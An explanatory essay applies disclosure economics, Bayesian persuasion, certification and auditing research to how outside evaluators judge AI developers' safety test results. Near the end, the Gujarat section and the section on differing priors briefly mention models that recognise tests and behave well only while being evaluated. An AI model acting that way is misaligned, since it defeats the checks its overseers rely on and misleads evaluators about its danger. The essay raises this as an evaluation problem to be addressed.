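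However, the evaluator may need to announce in advance that it will treat silence as a red result. If developers never showed their results, an evaluator with a green test would put the danger at 2.7% and release the model. A developer with a green result would then gain nothing by showing it, and developers with red results could stay silent without raising suspicion. With a score, almost every developer can improve the evaluator's estimate by disclosing, but with a yes-or-no decision some don't need to. If the evaluator announces the policy, a developer with a green result must show it to get a release. Only developers with red results then stay silent, so the evaluator is correct to treat silence as red.

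### When the test may not exist

Company managers often keep earnings forecasts to themselves, even though publishing them would affect the share price but not the earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tries to explain this with a model in which investors cannot be sure that the manager has a forecast at all. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news.

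A developer can do the same with a red test. Let *q* be the probability that it ran the test, and suppose it shows every green result and hides every red one. If the model is dangerous, the developer is silent when it ran no test, which has probability 1 − *q*, or when it ran one that came out red, which has probability 0.8 × *q*. The total is 1 − 0.2 × *q*. If the model is safe, the same reasoning gives 1 − 0.8 × *q*. An evaluator with a green result starts from odds of danger of 1 to 36, so after hearing nothing from the developer it puts the odds at

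(1 − 0.2 × *q*) / (36 × (1 − 0.8 × *q*)).

Its threshold of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. It therefore releases the model if

19 × (1 − 0.2 × *q*) < 36 × (1 − 0.8 × *q*),

which simplifies to 25 × *q* < 17, or *q* < 68%.

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Probability of danger after silence | Evaluator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | Release |
| 50% | 4.0% | Release |
| 68% | 5.0% | Indifferent |
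| 90% | 7.5% | Withhold |
| 100% | 10% | Withhold |

Below 68%, the evaluator releases the model whenever its own test is green, just as it did when the developer could not prove anything, so the possibility of disclosure does not benefit the evaluator. Above 68%, it blocks the model of any developer that stays silent. This includes developers that never ran a test, even though the evaluator's green result alone would have justified releasing their models.

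The 68% figure depends on how accurate the tests are. If the developer's test were 95% accurate, silence would be more suspicious, and the developer could hide a red result only if *q* were below 51%. If the evaluator's test were 90% accurate, its green result would outweigh a red result from the developer, leaving a 4.7% probability of danger. The evaluator would then release the model even if it knew about the red result.

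An evaluator can gain a good deal from learning whether a test exists. With *q* at 50%, knowing this would raise the evaluator's average value from 0.34 to 0.42, because it could treat silence as red when there was a test and as uninformative when there was none. Developers could reveal this by publicly registering tests before running them. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds something similar for company managers, who withhold less when investors are more likely to learn whether the firm has information. But a register could also lead developers to avoid testing, because in the example a developer known to have no test gets an average of 0.64, compared with 0.56 for one known to have a test.

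AI developers can have innocent reasons for not having a test result. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, discuss models that companies use for their own research and engineering. They point out that the more complex tests of a model's ability to do such work are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. They suggest that developers report scores after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. With a fixed schedule, a missing score would be conspicuous.

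Charnock and colleagues examine rules on what developers must report about their internal use of AI models. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks for a description of how a company has used its model. Neither specifies what developers should disclose about this use. If a report omits a test, a reader cannot tell whether the developer is hiding the result, never ran the test, or didn't think anyone wanted the result.

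### When disclosure is costly

A developer may also keep quiet about a good result because disclosing it would help competitors. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia studied such costs in 1983 and showed that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better news must be before a manager will publish it (Richarson, 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose that disclosing makes a developer lose the equivalent of 10 points. Developers with scores below 20 stay silent, and the evaluator correctly estimates their average score at 10. A developer with exactly 20 is indifferent, since disclosing leaves it with 20 − 10 = 10, the same as silence. The threshold is twice the loss from disclosing. If the loss is 25, half of all developers stay silent, and if it is 50 or more, nobody discloses.

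Richarson adds that, according to a later paper by Verrecchia, managers disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information does them more harm. The harm from disclosing can also shrink over time. Zhu's slides on Verrecchia's 1983 paper suggest this could help explain why firms report some accounting figures late. A developer's training plans, for example, may be sensitive before a launch and of little use to rivals a few months later.

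Charnock and colleagues list several ways disclosure could harm AI developers. Figures on how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy or show that it is training a new model. Details of safeguards could help attackers get around them. Reporting that a model works with little human oversight could attract regulators' attention. In this last case, unlike the others, the developer is harmed because the evaluator or the public learns about a risk. An evaluator has good reason to sympathize with a developer that is protecting trade secrets, but much less reason to excuse one that withholds information for fear of scrutiny.

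An evaluator that cannot tell these motives apart has the same problem as one that doesn't know whether a test exists. Suppose every developer in the two-test example has run its test, but some would never show their records because their secrets are too valuable. If the evaluator cannot identify these developers and they make up more than 32% of the total, the others can withhold red results and be mistaken for developers protecting secrets.

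Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish summaries and either give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties or publish those details later. This would make disclosure less risky, so fewer developers would have an excuse for silence. But the public would still see only the summaries, and a sceptical reader would assume the worst that a summary's wording allows.

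In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) show that more public information can lead a manager to disclose more voluntarily. The manager's investors have private information of their own, as an evaluator does if it has run its own test, and the manager still discloses only sufficiently good news. By analogy, a developer won't necessarily disclose less once outsiders have published their own findings.

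### Do people read silence correctly?

Even if a developer has the evidence and can show it freely, unravelling requires an evaluator that is sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people are that sceptical. In its laboratory game, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders could not lie about the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

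The theory predicts that senders will show every number except perhaps 1, and that receivers will guess 1 when they see nothing. If receivers instead guessed 3, the average of all five numbers, senders with a 4 or 5 would show their number. The remaining numbers would average 2, so senders with a 3 would show theirs too, and then so would senders with a 2.

In the experiment, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about numbers they were not shown. Senders seem to have taken advantage of this, because how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do. Their expectations were accurate on average. For instance, a sender with a 2 does better by saying nothing if they expect the receiver to then guess 2.5. Receivers' guesses matched the beliefs they stated, which suggests that they misjudged what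 silence meant rather than how to respond to it.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Evaluators are often in that position, because a result that a developer withholds may never come out. Professional evaluators may be more suspicious than people playing a laboratory game, but their problem is also harder, because they may not know whether the developer has a result, whereas receivers in the game knew that the sender had a number. A small misjudgement can change the decision. Suppose an evaluator in the two-test example has a green result and the developer is hiding a red one. If the evaluator thinks there is an even chance that the developer never ran its test, when every developer runs one, it will put the danger at 4% instead of 10% and release the model.

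### Why capability is hard to signal

The evaluator also has to know which results the developer would prefer to hide, which is often unclear for capability tests. A model that is good at finding software flaws is more useful to both customers and criminals. If a developer publishes nothing about its model's hacking ability, it may be hiding a high score from regulators or a low one from customers.

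Publishing a high score is ambiguous too, because it both warns the public about a danger and advertises the model. Charnock and colleagues treat such scores as a rough guide to risk, and they note that Anthropic disclosed a large increase in the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model before releasing it.

A developer's eagerness to deploy is just as hard to interpret. Milgrom notes that economic models of signalling require the signal to vary consistently with the hidden quality. In one famous model, more talented workers get more education, so employers can infer talent from education. An evaluator might similarly hope that developers of safer models are more eager to release them, because they have less to fear from an accident. The next table shows how capability can upset this relationship. The developer loses 4 from a dangerous release, as before, but gains 5 instead of 1 from the safe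 release of an advanced model.

| Model | Gain from a safe release | Probability of danger | Average value of release to developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, lower risk | 1 | 3% | 0.85 |
| Ordinary, higher risk | 1 | 15% | 0.25 |
| Advanced, lower risk | 5 | 3% | 4.73 |
| Advanced, higher risk | 5 | 15% | 3.65 |

Among equally capable models, the developer of the safer one is more eager to release it. If all models were ordinary, a release fee of 0.5 would keep the riskier ones off the market. But the developer of a risky advanced model values its release more than four times as highly as the developer of a safe ordinary model does. A fee of 1 would therefore keep both safe and risky ordinary models off the market, but not the risky advanced one. Likewise, a developer that refuses to delay a release by a month may be confident that the model is safe, or it may just have a lot of money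 at stake.

A bond that the developer forfeits only if the model proves dangerous works better, because its expected cost depends on the risk. A bond of 26 would cost a developer 0.78 on average at a 3% risk and 3.9 at a 15% risk. Only the two lower-risk models would then be worth releasing. The bond works like a warranty, which costs more for the seller of an unreliable product. However, the bond would have to be more than six times the developer's own loss from a dangerous release, and a company might be unable to pay it after a disaster.

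### How to score what a developer does not disclose

Evaluators that publish ratings must decide how to treat what a developer has not disclosed. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes two options in a forum post on outside risk assessment. The evaluator can give a bad score to a developer that does not provide enough access, or it can give its best guess.

Shlegeris writes that if evaluators use their best guess about what a developer hasn't disclosed, a developer that is doing surprisingly badly is better off staying silent. If they instead give bad scores for silence, other people cannot take the ratings at face value, and developers can more easily dismiss the evaluator as ignorant. He thinks such dismissals probably work especially well on a company's own employees, who can see more than the evaluator can. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated AI companies,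 at first gave Google a poor rating for security because the company had disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible or useful to them.

If safety scores range from 0 to 100 and disclosure lowers a developer's payoff by 10 points, we can compare the two options with a third, in which the evaluator gives silent developers the average score of all developers.

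| Score given for silence | Developers who stay silent | Their average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 50, the average of all developers | Those below 60 | 30 |
| 10, the best estimate given their silence | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 0, the worst possible score | Those below 10 | 5 |

Giving silent developers the general average encourages most developers to stay silent and overrates those who do by 20 points on average. The best estimate is lower, because silent developers tend to be worse than the rest. An evaluator that uses the best estimate gets 80% of developers to disclose. Giving silence a score of 0 raises this to 90% but underrates the remaining silent developers by 5 points on average. If disclosure cost nothing, the best estimate for a silent developer would be 0, and the evaluator would not have to choose between accuracy and encouraging disclosure.

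Shlegeris thinks it may be hard to get the people who use these assessments to accept worst-case assumptions, but that it is plausibly worth trying. An evaluator could limit the damage to its credibility by publishing two figures, one for what the developer has demonstrated and another for its own best estimate of the risk. Employees who know that their company's security is good could then accept a low figure for what it has demonstrated. Developers would still have an incentive to disclose only if customers or regulators acted on the figure for what had been demonstrated.

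A gatekeeper can create the incentive to test without distorting its estimate, because it can refuse to approve a model without claiming that the model is dangerous. Suppose only half of the developers in the two-test example run their test. An evaluator with a green result honestly estimates a 4% chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous, but it could still refuse to approve any model without the developer's test result. If developers did not change their behaviour, this rule would lower the evaluator's average value from 0.34 to 0.25, because it would block many safe models. The evaluator would gain from the rule if it raised the share of developers who run the test above 68%. Under the rule, running the test is worth 0.56 on average to a developer, so developers would run it if it cost less than that.

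## Who designs the test and who pays for it

A gatekeeper that refuses to approve any model without a test result still has to decide which tests count. If the developer designs the test, it can bias the outcome in its favour even if it publishes every result honestly.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially thinks the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor must report everything the investigation finds, but chooses which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the incriminated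 defendants are then guilty, which meets the judge's threshold, so the judge convicts everyone incriminated, or 60% of all defendants.

### A test designed to pass

Suppose a developer gains 1 from every deployment, whatever the harm. The only evidence about its model is a test that the developer designs, and it must publish the result. The prior probability that the model is dangerous is 10%, and the evaluator approves the model if that probability, given the test result, is no higher than 5%.

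The developer's best test passes every safe model and 47% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous, so 947 pass, including 47 dangerous ones. Just under 5% of the models that pass are dangerous, and the evaluator rationally approves every model that passes, even though it knows exactly how the developer designed the test.

| Test | Models approved | Dangerous models approved | Average value to evaluator |
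|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Perfect test | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Developer's best test | 94.7% | 47% | 0 |

To find this test, Kamenica and Gentzkow use the fact that a rational evaluator's posteriors must average out to its prior. The developer wants approval as often as possible, so a pass should leave the risk as high as the evaluator will tolerate, which is 5%. A fail should use up as much risk as possible, so it should mean certain danger. If a share *x* of models pass, then

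5% × *x* + 100% × (1 − *x*) = 10%,

which gives *x* = 90/95, or 94.7%. The evaluator gains nothing on average, because at a risk of 5% it is indifferent between approving a model and withholding it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication, such as cheap talk or voluntary disclosure, would give the developer more.

### What the result depends on

Above all, the developer must commit to the test, meaning that the evaluator knows which test the developer chose and the developer cannot alter the result. If the evaluator couldn't see the design, the developer would choose a test that any system would pass, and the evaluator would learn nothing from a pass.

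Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Even letting the developer withhold the result would not change the outcome, because an evaluator that knew about the test would treat silence as a fail. The developer would also have no reason to run more tests afterwards, since a pass already secures approval and a fail leaves the evaluator in no doubt. Their clearest real example is medicine, where major journals consider a clinical trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. An outsider who relies on an AI developer's public documents usually knows much less about how the developer ran its tests.

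The parties must also have the same prior, and the developer must know no more than the evaluator when it chooses the test. If the developer had already seen a red result in private, its choice of a lenient test might reveal that result to the evaluator.

The 47% figure also holds only if the developer profits from releasing a model it knows to be dangerous. The developer in the two-test example loses 4 from a dangerous release, so it would choose a perfect test if one existed. With imperfect tests, it can still gain from how the test is designed. Suppose the developer runs both of the 80% accurate tests, the evaluator has none, and the developer commits to publishing only a pass or a fail, where a model fails if both results are red. Then 90% of models pass, 4% of those are dangerous, and the evaluator approves them all. The average values are 0.72 to the developer and 0.18 to the evaluator,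 the same as if the developer had seen both results and made the decision itself. If the developer had to publish both results separately, the evaluator would approve only 58% of models, and its average value would rise to 0.50.

An evaluator with its own test is in a much stronger position. In the earlier example, the developer gains from every deployment. If the evaluator now has one 80% accurate test, a pass on the developer's test that leaves a 5% risk of the model being dangerous leads to approval only if the evaluator's own test is green. The developer does better with a test convincing enough that the evaluator approves even after a red result, which requires a pass to leave a risk of 1.3%. The developer's best test then passes 12% of dangerous models instead of 47%, and the evaluator's average value rises from 0 to 0.68. The evaluator's own result never changes the decision in this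 case, but the developer designs a better test because the evaluator has one.

All of this assumes that the evaluator reasons correctly about how the developer chose its evidence. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which a researcher could manipulate sample selection to win an evaluator's approval. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators deviated from it significantly.

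### Who controls when testing stops

Developers usually gather evidence over weeks or months, and whoever decides when testing stops has another way to influence the outcome. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) study this in *Research and the Approval Process*, using a model based on Abraham Wald's 1945 theory of when to stop collecting data. Their main application is drug approval, but the model fits an AI developer that must pay for its own tests.

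The developer tests continuously and everyone sees the results. The estimated probability that the model is dangerous rises and falls until it is low enough for the evaluator to approve the model or high enough for the developer to give up. The developer gains from approval whether or not the model is dangerous. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, which roughly follow the history of American drug regulation.

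Under informer authority, the developer may ask for approval once, and the evaluator can only accept or refuse. The developer asks as soon as the risk falls to the evaluator's threshold of 5%. If testing were free and took no time, the developer would give up only when danger was certain, and the evaluator would again approve 94.7% of models. The developer can therefore get the same outcome as the specially designed test by choosing when to stop an ordinary one.

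In the second arrangement, the evaluator can always ask for more tests but cannot commit to a standard. When the risk is 5%, the evaluator expects to gain nothing from approval, so it loses nothing by waiting, and the developer pays for the extra evidence. The evaluator therefore waits for a lower risk before approving. The developer anticipates this and gives up sooner when the results are bad.

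In the third case, the evaluator commits to a standard before testing begins. Henry and Ottaviani show that the evaluator should choose a more lenient standard than it would apply without the commitment, because leniency keeps the developer testing. Both sides are then better off than they would be without the commitment.

The next table applies their model to the running example. It assumes that delay alone causes no loss, that the developer gains 1 from approval, and that testing is expensive enough that a developer facing a 5% standard gives up when the risk reaches about 40%.

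| Risk at which the evaluator approves | Risk at which the developer gives up | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved | Average value to evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 91% | 43% | 0 |
| 3% | 30.7% | 81% | 22% | 0.30 |
| 1.8% | 22.4% | 66% | 11% | 0.38 |
| 1% | 14.6% | 37% | 3% | 0.27 |
| 0.5% | Never starts testing | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The evaluator does best by committing to a standard of 1.8%. A standard of 1% lets through fewer dangerous models, but the developer abandons most of the safe ones before they can meet it. Without commitment, the evaluator in this example would keep asking for one more test because it loses nothing by waiting, and a developer that expected this would never start.

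Henry and Ottaviani judge the arrangements by the sum of both sides' payoffs, including the cost of research. If testing is free and nobody minds delay, commitment by the evaluator is best, because the evaluator can insist on certainty. But if testing is expensive enough, informer authority gives the higher total. In the example, the total is 0.59 under informer authority and 0.57 if the evaluator commits to 1.8%.

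This comparison gives the developer's profit the same weight as everyone else's gains and losses. The developer receives the whole 0.59 under informer authority. Someone who cared less about the developer's profit than about harm to the public would prefer the commitment, even if tests are expensive.

An evaluator could do better by adjusting its standard during testing than by using any fixed one. Henry and Ottaviani describe a 2017 result by McClellan in which the evaluator starts with a strict standard and relaxes it a little whenever the developer is about to give up, though never beyond its own threshold. Lowering the standard after bad results keeps the developer testing models that may still turn out to be safe.

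Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcome is the same whether the test results are public or seen only by the developer, as long as the developer can prove what it found and the evaluator can observe how long it spent testing. An evaluator of an AI model would therefore need to know when the developer began testing and whether it had stopped and restarted.

### Tests that developers cannot see

A developer that knows the test in advance can also train its model for it. Truong, Wang and colleagues ask in *Strategic Evaluation* whether an evaluator can prevent this by keeping the test secret. They study training for broad coverage of capabilities and do not model approval. The evaluator wants a model that performs well on everything that matters to society, and the developer wants a high score.

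In their game, a task is anything that produces a score for a model, such as a set of legal questions in Portuguese. Each task has a weight that reflects its importance to society. The developer and the evaluator each know of some tasks but perhaps not all of them, and the developer may know of some that the evaluator has never considered. The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and turn the results into a score.
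2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer chooses whichever model scores highest on that set. Truong and colleagues prove that no such set can guarantee that the chosen model is the best one for society if the evaluator doesn't know every task. They add one important task outside the set, on which some other model does far better. The developer has no reason to choose that model, because the task doesn't affect the score. A fixed test could still work well if the omitted tasks required the same skills, but the evaluator can't be sure they do.

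Suppose the evaluator draws one task at random and the developer doesn't know which tasks are in the pool. The developer's best response is to maximise its average score over the tasks it thinks the evaluator might draw. If it thinks the pool may include Portuguese law, it trains for Portuguese law, even if the evaluator has no such test. The evaluator therefore benefits when the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test.

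Truong and colleagues limit how far the resulting model can fall short of the best one for society. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probability that the developer expects for any group of tasks and that group's true weight, and let *B* be the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. The shortfall is then at most

4 × *B* × *d*.

If the developer's expectations are exactly right, *d* is zero and the developer chooses the best model. If *d* is 10 percentage points, the shortfall is at most 0.4 × *B*. This guarantee is fairly weak. The shortfall can never exceed *B*, so the formula is informative only when *d* is below 25 points.

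A score based on a single task is also very noisy. Drawing ten tasks instead of one cuts the variance of the score to about a tenth, but it shows the developer ten tasks. Over repeated rounds the developer learns what the evaluator tends to test and specialises again. For a developer that starts with correct expectations, Truong and colleagues bound the shortfall after it has seen *m* tasks, out of a universe of *F*, by

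4 × *B* × *m* / (*m* + *F*).

If the universe has 400 tasks and each round reveals ten, the bound is about 0.1 × *B* after one round and 0.8 × *B* after ten rounds. After 14 rounds it exceeds *B*, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The developer is learning the kinds of task rather than the individual questions, so replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. The evaluator has to find out what its tests miss, for instance from reports of failures in use, and shift its tests towards those gaps. If it does this fast enough, the shortfall eventually shrinks again.

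Truong and colleagues illustrate these results with a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam-style questions for language models. From the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions, they estimated eight underlying skills and how much each question depends on each skill. They then simulated a developer with a fixed capacity to divide among the skills. The evaluator's tests covered four of the eight skills, which left it with 90 of the simulation's 400 tasks.

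When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills however many tasks it included. When the tasks were drawn at random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best outcome for society. Over 200 rounds, the shortfall from that outcome grew steadily if the evaluator never corrected its tests, and grew faster if it revealed more tasks each time. With correction, the shortfall rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

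The simulation uses real data for the skills but relies on the model's assumptions for the developer's behaviour, so it cannot show how actual companies respond to secret tests. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs are hard to measure and that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability.

A similar argument applies to approval. Suppose a model could have ten different flaws, each of which costs the developer 0.1 to fix, and the evaluator has the budget to check for only two. If the evaluator announces which two, the developer fixes those and leaves the other eight. If the evaluator picks two at random and keeps them secret, a developer that leaves one flaw unfixed saves 0.1 but has a 20% chance of being caught. If rejection costs the developer 1, its expected loss is 0.2, more than it saves, so it fixes all ten. Secrecy works here without anyone holding a mistaken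 belief, but only if the evaluator is able to check for any of the ten flaws.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

An evaluator that controls its own tests may still have reasons to disclose little of what it finds. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri analysed this problem in a 1999 article, *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*. In his model, a certifier with no competitors sets a fee and commits to a rule for what it will disclose. Sellers know the quality of their products and decide whether to pay. The certifier can learn the quality of any product at no cost, and buyers are rational.

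Suppose developers' safety scores are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and customers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If the certifier publishes exact scores, it earns the most by charging a fee of 25, which developers with scores above 50 pay. Uncertified models have an average score of 25 and sell for 25, so a developer with a score of exactly 50 keeps 25 whether it pays the fee or not. Half the developers pay, and the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per developer.

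The certifier can earn four times as much by revealing nothing. If customers assume that an uncertified model has a score of 0, every developer will pay up to 50 for a certificate that shows only that the developer bought one. Since all developers buy it, certified models have an average score of 50, and customers are right to pay 50 for them. The certifier takes the whole amount. Developers pay to avoid looking like the worst, which is also why they disclose in the unravelling argument.

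If some products would do buyers more harm than good, a certificate given to everyone may be worthless. Lizzeri found that a monopoly certifier then reveals only whether quality is above a minimum standard. In the example at the start of this section, a certifier paid for each model it passes would choose the same test as the developer, because that test produces the most passes an evaluator will accept.

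Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A rival can attract the best sellers by offering to publish their exact quality for a lower fee, and once those sellers leave, the uninformative certificate loses value. This result assumes that certifiers follow their disclosure rules and never lie. If they can lie, competition may reward whichever certifier gives the most favourable report.

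### Paying pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Under the rules, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

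Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the regulator over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, with these changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
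- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at plants under the old system, without using them to reward or punish anyone. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings.

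Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Auditors under the old system had understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the reform raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations relative to the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

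Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for readings far above the limit.

The trial introduced all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire for the next audit instead of being assigned someone at random.

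### From pollution to AI models

The conflict of interest that the Gujarat reform addressed can arise wherever a company chooses and pays its own evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop AI developers from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, which could perform something like Gujarat's back-checks. The Gujarat trial is good evidence that such reforms can change what auditors report, even at audit firms that had filed false reports for years.

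Back-checks would be harder to design for AI. In Gujarat, everyone agreed on which pollutants to measure and how, so a second reading showed whether the auditor had reported the first honestly. A second team could rerun an AI evaluator's test on the same version of a model and catch an invented result. But it would not discover that the test measured the wrong thing, or that a more skilful tester could have drawn out a dangerous ability. If evaluators' accuracy pay depended only on matching each other's results, they might be less willing to try better methods.

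The reform also left a weakness in both kinds of audit. Auditors in Gujarat arranged visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day and switch them off afterwards. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test poses the same problem, and a back-check would not expose it if the model recognised that as a test too.

Random assignment requires enough interchangeable auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more volunteered than the trial needed. But few organisations can test an advanced model for biological or cyber risks, and a developer may object to showing its most sensitive records to whichever one it is assigned. A government or an industry fund could still choose the evaluator and pay it a fixed fee, even if the choice isn't random. Because there are only a few major releases a year, it could also check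 every audit, rather than a fifth of them as in Gujarat.

The fall in emissions is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Plants cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. In the United States, a developer that receives an accurate report of danger can usually still deploy, so paying evaluators differently would improve the evidence but might not change the decision.

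## When the two sides start from different beliefs

Better pay can make evaluators more honest, but a developer and an evaluator who both believe an honest report can still disagree about the risk. This happens if they assigned different probabilities to danger before any testing. In the two-test example, both sides started with the same probability, 10%, as the common-prior assumption requires.

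### Does reason require a common prior?

Harsanyi and Aumann thought that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* cites a 1998 defence in which Aumann wrote that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". Philosophers call a general form of this view the Uniqueness Thesis, which says that any body of evidence supports only one fully rational attitude to a claim. A more modest form applies only to people with similar training, such as scientists who learned the same field in the same way.

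Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists treat probabilities differently from preferences. Savage's theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. Economists let one person prefer apples and another pears without calling either irrational, yet most of their work on private information assumes that everyone has the same prior. Morris also argued that a common prior rules out too much, because rational people who shared one could never disagree publicly, and such disagreement seems to happen often.

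There is a good reply to Morris's second argument. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* shows that people with a common prior can still disagree publicly if it is not common knowledge which prior they share, that they all update by Bayes' rule, or that nobody updates on a falsehood. Disagreements between scientists or jurors therefore do not prove that their priors differ. This reply does not address the comparison with preferences.

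The economist Robin Hanson (2006) concluded that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. To keep a different prior, a person has to believe that their own would have been different only if the risk had been different, while other people's priors vary for reasons unrelated to the risk. Suppose the developer's staff are optimistic because optimists tend to join AI companies, and the evaluator's staff are pessimistic because worriers tend to join safety institutes. If both sides accept this account, neither can claim that its starting point is better informed, and by Hanson's argument they should not keep different priors. This standard is hard to meet because few people know what produced their first impressions.

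The assumption that a developer and an evaluator share a common prior is more plausible for some probabilities than for others. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a blog post, notes that when a situation has natural odds, economists usually assume that everyone's prior agrees with them. A long record of a test's errors provides such odds, but there are too few similar models to provide them for the chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. In that case, economists assume a common prior mostly for convenience, because it lets them attribute every difference of opinion to information. They can still prove results without this assumption, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim that "anything can happen" when priors differ.

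### What shared evidence leaves unchanged

Suppose the developer starts with a 5% estimate of the probability of danger and the evaluator starts with 10%. They have the same risk threshold of 20%, share every test result and agree that each test is 80% accurate. The developer's odds of danger are 1 to 19 and the evaluator's are 1 to 9, which is 2.1 times as high. Each result multiplies both sides' odds by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 2.1 however many tests they run.

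| Shared evidence | Developer's probability | Evaluator's probability | Decisions at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two green | 0.3% | 0.7% | Both deploy |
| One green | 1.3% | 2.7% | Both deploy |
| None | 5% | 10% | Both deploy |
| One red | 17% | 31% | Only the developer deploys |
| Two red | 46% | 64% | Both withhold |

After one red result, the two sides make opposite decisions despite having the same evidence and threshold. After one green result, their beliefs are only 1.4 percentage points apart and they agree, but with a shared threshold of 2% they would disagree there instead. The distance between their beliefs therefore matters less than whether the threshold lies between them.

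More evidence usually resolves the disagreement when the model is safe, because most test results are favorable and eventually bring both sides' risk estimates well below the deployment threshold. This takes longer the further apart the two sides start.

The constant ratio also depends on both sides interpreting the tests in the same way. Suppose the evaluator believes that dangerous models recognise tests and pass them as often as safe ones do. The evaluator then learns nothing from a green result, so its probability of danger stays at 10% while the developer's falls to 1.3%. The evaluator's odds are now 8.4 times the developer's, and every further green result increases that ratio.

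### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tested whether a long discussion could close a much larger gap. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes a project with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Over eight weeks, they read background material, debated, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. They also estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100.

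The median estimate among the worried participants fell from 25% to 20%, and among the sceptics it rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. A sceptic who started at 0.1% would need to see five more red results than green ones from 80% accurate tests to pass the worried group's starting estimate of 25%.

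Since the participants had weeks to exchange evidence, unshared information probably explains little of the remaining gap. Different priors are one explanation, but the participants may also have distrusted each other's judgement or interpreted the same evidence differently. The forecasts predate today's models, so we can't infer from them what the same people would say now.

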